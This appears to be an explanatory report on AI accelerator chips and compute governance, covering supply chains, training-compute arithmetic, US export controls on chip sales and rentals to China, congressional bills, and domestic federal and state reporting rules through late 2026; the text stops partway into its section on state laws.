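# Control of AI chips and compute: United States limits on China and at home

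## What are AI accelerators, and how can access to them be controlled?

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for AI calculations. Developers need thousands of them at a time to train a leading AI model and thousands more to run it for the public, and they want more than the industry can supply. Governments now treat the chips as a way to influence who develops AI and how quickly. Under its export controls, the United States requires a government licence to send many of the best chips to China, but at home it sets almost no limit on how many a company may buy or what the company computes with them.

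### What the chips do

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. To process text, a computer turns it into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds up the products, layer after layer. Within a layer, most of these multiplications do not depend on one another, so a machine can do them all at once. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores suited to long chains of varied instructions, while an accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs (which descend from graphics chips), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the leading examples in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

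Engineers count the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and rate a chip by how many it can do per second. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022 at about $34,000, has a peak speed of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second when each number takes up 16 bits. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so a speed rating means little without the number of bits, and the American export rules multiply the two. "Compute" is the general word for computing power, whether counted in chips, operations or chip-hours (one chip running for one hour).

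A single chip cannot hold a leading model in its memory and would need millennia to train it, so developers spread the job over many chips, giving each group a different slice of the data or a different part of the model. The chips exchange results at every step so that they all continue from the same updated weights. Chips sit idle while they wait for these results, so they are usually placed close together, eight to a server in the H100 generation, with very fast networking between the servers. They also use a lot of electricity. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, calculated that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

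Training runs a model through enormous amounts of data and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but one copy runs on a cluster of only a few. Serving the public takes many copies, though. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, with around a billion users, split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development.

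R&D compute covers much more than the final training run that produces a named model. It also includes small-scale experiments, synthetic training data, models that the company never releases and, increasingly, AI agents that do research themselves. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they found 12.3% and 22.6%. Three companies are a small sample. The figures also measure dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the operations performed is probably higher. Even so, a rule that covered only final training runs would probably miss most of the compute spending that goes into building better models.

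### From design to user

American companies design most accelerators. Nvidia is the largest designer by a wide margin, followed by Google, Amazon and AMD; Huawei is the main Chinese designer. Nearly all of the American designers' accelerators are made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips for others. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, although it is also investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication. To print the finest features onto silicon, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Huawei, which American controls cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

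An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the logic and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make most of it. By the end of 2025, HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Advanced packaging then joins the memory and logic on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. Work that exceeds TSMC's capacity goes to the Taiwanese firm SPIL and the American companies Amkor and Intel, according to TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity*.

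Some of these steps constrain supply much more tightly than others. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four big American AI chip designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the rest of the logic went into phones, personal computers and other products. Packaging held production back in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory did, and the memory shortage looks set to last through 2027. When logic runs short, AI chip designers can outbid phone makers for more of it, but they already buy almost all the HBM. Restricting HBM would therefore limit accelerator output much more directly than restricting logic would.

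Server makers mount the finished chips on boards with ordinary processors, power supplies and cooling. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this assembly, at plants in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere, and Dell and Supermicro are prominent American sellers. Many of the servers go to cloud providers, which own data centers and rent out the machines in them. The largest cloud providers outside China are the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Google, followed by Oracle and the specialist CoreWeave. The end users include OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all of their hardware, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, which use their parent companies' machines.

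### Why governments reach for the hardware

Building an AI model takes skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can govern compute more easily than the other inputs because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and very few firms produce it.

A large cluster is hard to hide because it fills a building the size of several football fields, needs permits and cooling, and draws as much power as a town. However, an owner could put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture of a data center does not show what the machines are computing.

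It is also simple to exclude someone from a chip. Whoever holds it can refuse others access, if necessary by unplugging it, and nobody else can use the capacity that one user is occupying. Algorithms are harder to restrict. Once a method is public, anyone can copy it with almost no effort, and even the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Trained models are nearly as hard to restrict. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

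Chips are easy to count and their speed and memory are easy to measure, whereas researchers' talent has no comparable unit, and civil liberties rightly restrict what a government may do to control people. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain also have one to three manufacturers, compared with between 6 and 59 worldwide for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

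Some of these advantages will last longer than others. Chips will remain physical and countable, but the number of suppliers could grow, partly because export controls give the countries they shut out a reason to build their own. Egan (2025), who favours using compute as a lever, warns in *Global Compute and National Security* that China's investments could eventually produce a viable supply chain beyond American control.

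### From FLOP to chips and time

Because chips and operations are both countable, a regulator can translate a limit on one into a limit on the other. The total size of a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each one sustains per second, multiplied by the length of the run in seconds. Rearranged for time:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × sustained FLOP per second)

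Proposals from several governments have used 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 7,900 years to complete a run of that size. Ten thousand such chips would need about nine and a half months, and 100,000 would need about 29 days. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth as much, which 10,000 of these chips would reach in about 29 days.

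The sustained speed is the uncertain number in this example. An H100's peak is 9.89 × 10^14, so the example assumes that the chips do useful work at about 40% of their peak. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At those rates, 10,000 chips would take between eleven months and just over two years. An outsider who knows only how many chips a company holds can therefore estimate its largest possible run to within a factor of two or three. That is precise enough to distinguish a frontier developer from a university, but not to enforce an exact threshold.

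The run in the example takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost between $100 million and $210 million at the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that drew wide attention for its low training cost, took 2.788 million H800-hours according to Epoch AI, about one twenty-fifth as many.

Over the past decade, developers have raised all three factors. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an estimate that larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for 33% and better chips for 27%. Under a cap on chip numbers alone, a developer could still increase compute by training for longer or buying faster chips.

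### Buying, renting and using

A government can step in when someone buys a chip, when someone rents it, or when someone puts it to a particular use.

Export controls on chips restrict buyers by placing duties on the seller, who must establish who the customer is and where the chips are going, and must hold a licence if the rules require one. Few companies sell advanced accelerators, so the government has few sellers to supervise. The controls are weaker after the sale, when the buyer can resell the chips or ship them elsewhere and the seller may never know.

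A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to use one over a network, which is known as remote access. A ban on sales does not prevent this unless it also covers rental. Rules on rental apply to the cloud provider. Rental has an advantage for regulators because the provider keeps the chip and can cut a customer off at any time. Providers also already record customers' chip-hours for billing. But a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Identity checks therefore work poorly unless providers share what they know.

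A rule on use applies to whoever runs the computation, including a company that owns its chips. It might forbid training runs above a certain size, or cap the compute that a developer devotes to R&D while leaving inference unrestricted. Such a rule most directly addresses what worries people about AI, but it is also the hardest for a regulator to apply, because the regulator has to know what the chips are doing and classify it. Westover and Sheffield (2026) attempt a definition in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, intended for laws or voluntary commitments that would slow AI development. They expect companies to relabel their work to escape a limit, so they would rather count some harmless activity as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research. Outsiders would also need figures they could check, and Anthropic has proposed in *Measurements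 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers publish how they allocate their compute.

Governments can combine these rules. Belfield suggests letting a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it submits its frontier training runs to oversight. Governments would then be using their control over sales, which is relatively easy, to enforce control over use, which is harder.

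### How far control over chips reaches

All of this assumes that a given amount of compute always produces the same capability, but researchers keep finding better ways to train models, so the same chips accomplish more each year. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold, and Barnett reports estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. In the example above, where 10,000 chips need nine and a half months, a year of progress would cut that time to about three months at the low end of these estimates and five days at the high end.

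Fixed compute thresholds become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train this year, an equally capable one may take a third of that or less next year, and so fall below a limit set at the old figure. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would cover smaller clusters and more owners. Barnett notes that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

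Compute still matters, because the company with the most chips can use the better methods too. Egan argues that advancing the frontier takes ever more compute even as last year's capabilities get cheaper. Researchers also need chips to test ideas for new methods, and some improvements help only in large training runs. Epoch AI credits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a gain of 10 to 50 times in large runs, and found that some similar innovations gave little benefit in small runs or even made results worse. Restricting chips therefore slows algorithmic progress to some degree, though nobody has measured well by how much.

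Hardware controls have two other weaknesses. Developers may learn to train a large model across many separate clusters, each too small to attract attention. Once a model exists, a thief or rival who obtains its weights needs only a few chips to run it, so the controls do far more to prevent developers from training a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards.

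## What does the United States forbid selling or renting to China?

The United States mostly requires licences for sales of AI chips to China rather than banning them outright. Exporters apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, which announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application. For the most powerful chips, BIS applies a "presumption of denial" and nearly always refuses. Since January 2026 it has reviewed applications for some less powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Since November 2026 exporters have also needed a licence to supply an overseas data center that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

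BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Nearly all advanced accelerators are made in Taiwan, so BIS also relies on its foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. An Nvidia chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia is therefore subject to American licensing even if it never enters the United States.

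### How BIS rates a chip

BIS rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 15,800. At 8 bits the speed doubles, so the TPP is the same. A designer therefore cannot change a chip's TPP by quoting its speed at a different precision. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000.

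The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, matters most in inference, because a model generates its answer one piece at a time and the chip must reread the model's weights for each piece. A chip with modest computing power but fast memory can therefore be good at inference even if it is poor at training.

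| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The B200 exceeds both limits, and exceeding either would exclude it. AMD's MI325X is less than one per cent below the TPP limit. The rule names the MI325X and the H200 as examples of eligible chips, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit products it had already decided to allow.

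### Four years of changing thresholds

The United States issued its first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to sell China any chip that both had a rating of at least 4,800, on a measure equivalent to TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the full arithmetic speed of its leading chips but had slower links, so it could sell them to China without a licence.

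A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. It dropped the test for links between chips, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a data-center chip under control. It also added a limit on performance density (TPP divided by chip area) to stop designers from splitting one powerful processor into several small ones that each stayed under the limit. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), the changes took effect on 17 November 2023 and kept the previous year's China-wide licence requirements. They also extended licensing to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they were located.

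Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new thresholds. It has about one-seventh of the H100's TPP but faster memory, which makes it useful for inference. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration reversed itself and promised licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from licensed sales to China. But by then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

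Over the same period, the government adopted and then abandoned a much broader system. In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The rule imposed a worldwide licence requirement on advanced chips and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, most countries faced national quotas, and China and other embargoed countries remained shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

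Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it until November 2026. For that year and a half, exporters had to work out which parts of the regulations BIS still meant to apply. One result was the May 2026 guidance described below.

### What the January 2026 rule allows

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence to sell the H200 to China, and BIS can still refuse one, but it no longer applies a presumption of denial to applicants who meet the rule's conditions. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year.

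The conditions fall on the exporter, who must certify each of them and supply evidence for some:

- American supply is sufficient, so that the exports will not delay orders from customers in the United States or take foundry capacity away from them.
- The total TPP of the product sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, for use in the United States, since the product went on sale.
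- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons uses, and no barred party will have remote access to them.
- The recipient screens its own customers and has described its physical security.
- The exporter has given BIS a list of intended cloud customers located in or controlled from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A recipient that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
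- An independent American laboratory has tested the chips in the United States and confirmed their specifications. The laboratory may test a sample that it picks from each batch.

Under the 50% cap, China can receive at most a third of the combined total shipped to the two countries, and a chip made only for China gets no allowance because none are shipped to American customers. The rule's summary also limits eligibility to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore could not design a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did with the H800 and H20. But the cap counts every unit shipped to American customers since launch, so it may be very loose for a chip that has been on sale for years.

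Several of the conditions depend on information that only the Chinese buyer has. The exporter passes on the buyer's account of its customers and security, and BIS promises to check "relevant elements" of the certifications. The laboratory test is more reliable, but it shows only what a chip can do, which nobody seriously disputes for an H200.

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. Applications to ship the same H200 to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do applications to ship it to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia. A parent company in Shenzhen therefore has a better chance of a licence than its own subsidiary abroad. The rule forces every licensed chip to pass through the United States, where the laboratory can test it and the government can tax it, though it looks perverse if the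 aim is to keep chips out of China.

The tax is a 25% import tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids BIS to charge fees for licence applications, so the earlier 15% revenue-sharing arrangement was legally doubtful. In January 2026 the President instead imposed a tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips, including the H200, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which permits tariffs on national security grounds. A chip made in Taiwan and bound for China has to enter the United States for testing, and the importer pays the duty then. The duty on a chip declared at $30,000 is $7,500. Chips imported for American data centers and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mostly on chips that will be re-exported.

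### How many chips China has bought

Even when the United States licenses a chip for sale, Chinese authorities may limit purchases. In early 2026 they discouraged companies from buying the H200 unless they needed to, and approved purchases selectively. Their response to the H20 had been similar. They want Chinese developers to use Chinese accelerators, and each reversal in American policy has given them another reason to distrust the supply.

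Sales eventually became substantial. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter it reported in November 2026 (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The number of chips depends on the price Nvidia negotiates with each buyer, but at the H100's launch price of about $34,000, it would be roughly 70,000. A company that had all of them and ran them at the speed assumed in the previous section's example could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. Each developer could do much less training if the chips were divided among several companies and used partly for inference.

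The amount was small for Nvidia, whose revenue for all of fiscal 2026 was about $216 billion, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed 2026). In November 2026 the company stopped the shipments, although it had American approval for them, and left Chinese data-center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter. A refusal by BIS was therefore not the immediate limit on legal H200 sales to China in late 2026. Nvidia and the Chinese government also affected how many chips reached China, so that quantity does not reflect the January rule alone.

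### Chinese companies outside China

A Chinese company can also buy chips through a subsidiary in another country and keep them there. The October 2023 rule had covered this case by requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Country Group D:5 is BIS's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

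For the most powerful class of chips, the AI Diffusion Rule then moved this requirement into its new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors.

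On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the requirement had applied continuously since November 2023, and that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule had never covered Chinese-owned companies. Because BIS presented this as a clarification, anyone who had sold to a Chinese-owned subsidiary without a licence in the preceding year might already have broken the law.

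The guidance softened this for data centers that already had the chips. "Bona fide operators" whose activities otherwise complied with the regulations could keep using and servicing them "until further notice". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS had not defined a bona fide operator.

The guidance also did not cover rental. If a Singaporean company bought the chips, installed them in Malaysia and rented them to a Chinese developer, the guidance did not apply because no Chinese-owned company had acquired the chips.

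### Renting chips abroad

BIS created this opening itself. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). At that time the question mostly concerned ordinary business software. Once AI developers began to rent thousands of accelerators at a time, the same reasoning let a Chinese company use chips it was not allowed to buy.

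The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released an interim final rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, while Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company suspected of diverting chips to China, was under scrutiny. The rule took effect when BIS published it on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing Axios, describes a year of delay in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted limits on rental because he feared more trade tension with China.

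The rule regulates the movement of chips and does not declare that renting out computing power is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies based in, or ultimately owned from, Macau or a D:5 country. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking. The text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the listed countries.

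"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, which is about 760 H200s or 333 B200s. This is far smaller than a frontier cluster. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 760 H200s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. But they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, since that run used H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. The threshold limits how much capacity a customer may use at one time, but not how long the customer may use it.

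A Chinese developer might try to stay under the threshold by renting from several data centers at once. The rule limits this by counting the combined capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a single whole. Sites connected closely enough to train one model together would probably count as linked. A developer could still run separate experiments, or serve users, on small clusters rented from unrelated companies without any of those operators exceeding the limit.

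The rule also covers some less obvious ways around it. A data center that buys chips to serve local customers needs a licence to use them later for Chinese customers, even if the current owner took no part in the original sale. American controls normally exempt foreign products in which American parts make up only a small share, but that exemption does not apply here, so chips built into a foreign-made server are still controlled. The rule also gives foundries and packaging companies fewer ways to treat an unapproved designer's advanced chip as uncontrolled, which makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have accelerators made abroad under another name.

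U.S. controls exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers and videos for social media users, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). The exemption spares large Chinese retail and social media companies that rent chips for their foreign businesses. Applying it requires somebody to know what the customer is computing, since the same chips can rank videos or train a language model.

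Data centers that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. New shipments have needed licences since 19 November, although some news reports mistook the 90 days for a delay of the whole rule. An existing operator that fails to get a licence may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to a business that has to keep buying new chips. BIS also makes claims about whether some past rental arrangements were lawful, but Morrison Foerster considers these claims contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion can cite it in their defence.

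The rule appears not to cover chips inside the United States. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a company does none of these when it rents chips in a Virginia data center to a customer in Beijing. Under the rule, a Chinese developer is therefore freer to rent a large cluster in the United States than in Malaysia. One could defend this difference by arguing that American authorities can watch an American provider more closely, but the customer gains the same capability in either country.

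### Five countries with extra licensing

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to unauthorised destinations (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026), and it reviews applications case by case. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Monthly reporting starts on 1 December 2026, according to Gayed.

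As a result, an American cloud provider can equip its own data center in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption does not cover the rental rule, which applies worldwide, so the American provider would still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. Singapore's government said it was consulting companies about the effects and did not condone using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' export controls.

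For the rest of the world, the November rule mostly loosened restrictions on paper. It repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the national quotas and the controls on model weights. It also restored an earlier list of countries that need licences, which includes much of the Middle East and Central Asia. Close allies can again buy without a licence, unless the chips are for a Chinese-owned company or a data center that serves such companies above the threshold.

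### Bills to put the controls into law

BIS can change all of these rules quickly because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to give notice and take public comments first. The H20 went from unrestricted to blocked to licensed in about four months. Several members of Congress want to write parts of the policy into statute, which a later administration could not undo by itself.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat exports of advanced chips to China and other adversaries somewhat like major arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before issuing a licence, and Congress would have 30 days to block the sale by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026, a week after BIS made it possible to export the H200 to China.

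The Chip Security Act would require exported advanced chips to have a means of verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved elsewhere or that someone had tampered with it.

The MATCH Act is a bill about chipmaking equipment. American toolmakers already face tight limits on sales to Chinese factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies can still supply some equipment that their American competitors cannot. The bill would press allied governments to adopt matching restrictions and, if they did not, extend American controls to their companies' products. It could affect how many accelerators China can make for itself, but it would not restrict the sale or rental of H200s this year.

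A fourth bill, from Representative Michael Lawler, would extend export controls to remote access, and ABC News reports that the House has passed it. The November rule applies to some of the same rentals, but only by controlling chip shipments. Lawler's bill would give BIS authority over the rental itself, so BIS could also regulate Chinese customers of data centers inside the United States.

Export bills often become law as part of the annual defense authorization act, which Congress usually finishes in December. ECRA passed as part of the act for fiscal year 2019. In early December 2026, it was still uncertain whether the act for fiscal year 2027 would include the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security or MATCH Acts.

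## What rules apply to the same chips inside the United States?

An American company can buy as many of Nvidia's best chips as Nvidia will sell it, and it needs no licence to install them in the United States. No federal law limits what it computes with them, and since January 2025 no federal rule has required it to report even its largest training runs. California, New York and Illinois require the biggest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not limit compute. BIS could not restrict domestic sales by amending its own regulations, because ECRA gives it authority only over particular kinds of transaction, which do not include sales between two American companies.

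### What ECRA counts as an export

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for export controls, an export includes "the shipment or transmission of the item out of the United States", in any manner. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within one foreign country. If Nvidia sends a server from California to Singapore, that is an export. If the buyer sends it on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, and if the Malaysian recipient sells it to someone else in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. BIS can require a licence at each step.

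ECRA also treats the "release or transfer of technology or source code" to a foreign person in the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Technology here means the information needed to develop, make or use an item. A chip designer in Austin may therefore need a licence before it shows controlled design files to a Chinese engineer on its own staff. But giving the same engineer an account on a server full of accelerators would release neither design information nor source code.

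Suppose Nvidia sells 20,000 B200s to an American company for a data center in Texas. BIS has no transaction to license when the buyer takes delivery, switches the chips on and trains a model. TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, so they enter the country as imports, which ECRA does not cover. The sale takes place in the United States, so it is not an in-country transfer, and nobody has released technology to a foreigner. The chips still fall within BIS's jurisdiction, as almost everything physically in the United States does, so the company would need a licence to send them to China later. Nvidia would also break the law by selling the chips if it knew that the buyer meant to smuggle them out.

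A Chinese-owned company may not need a licence to buy chips for use inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2026 guidance applied the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies to "all destinations outside the United States". A Shenzhen company's Delaware subsidiary could apparently buy chips for a data center in Virginia without a licence, while its Malaysian subsidiary would need one to buy them for a data center in Malaysia.

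### The reporting duties of 2023 to 2025

For about fifteen months, the federal government required companies to report very large uses of compute in the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies. Under the order, a company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations had to report its plans, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

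Anyone who acquired a very large cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The duty applied to clusters in a single data center with a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second and links of more than 100 gigabits per second between the machines. A cluster of exactly that size, running at 40% of its peak, would complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so the duty began at roughly the size needed to do a reportable run in a month.

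The cluster threshold was ambiguous, though, because the order did not specify how many bits each operation used. At 16 bits, reaching 10^20 operations per second would take about 101,000 H100s, and 20,000 B200s would reach only 4.5 × 10^19. At 4 bits, the same B200s are four times as fast and would reach 1.8 × 10^20, well above the threshold. The export rules avoid this ambiguity by using TPP.

In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation to make the reporting duties permanent. Companies would have had to report every quarter on any training runs or clusters above the thresholds, whether current or planned for the next six months, and BIS could have asked follow-up questions. The proposal kept the figures of 10^26 and 10^20 but raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. It would not have given BIS the power to stop a run, however large.

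President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* describes as a sign of a lighter touch on AI regulation. BIS never finalised its proposal. The duties rested on an executive order rather than a new statute, so a new president could end them without an act of Congress.

Trump's June 2026 order instead tells security agencies to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The scheme for giving the government access to these models is largely voluntary. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a passage stating that the order creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,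 or permitting requirement" for new models. Testing capabilities measures what people worry about more directly than counting operations does. But officials can't test a model until it exists, while a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it.

### Knowing who rents the chips

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a separate rule for cloud providers. The rule was meant to carry out an order that President Trump had signed on his last full day in office in January 2021, aimed at foreign hackers who rented American servers under false names. By the time of the proposal, Biden's order had added AI training to the purposes of Trump's order. American providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, keep records such as payment details and internet addresses, and certify each year that they were doing so. They would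 also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Their foreign resellers would have had to check customers as well.

The proposal would also have burdened domestic customers, because a provider must check every customer to learn which ones are foreign. Commerce has not issued a final rule. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the basis for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks, which rest on his own 2021 order.

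In June 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a much weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers choose whether to tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that chose not to check a large customer's background would have nothing to report.

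### Three state laws

States have gone further than the federal government in regulating AI developers, and they also use compute to decide whom to regulate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic information about it on release.

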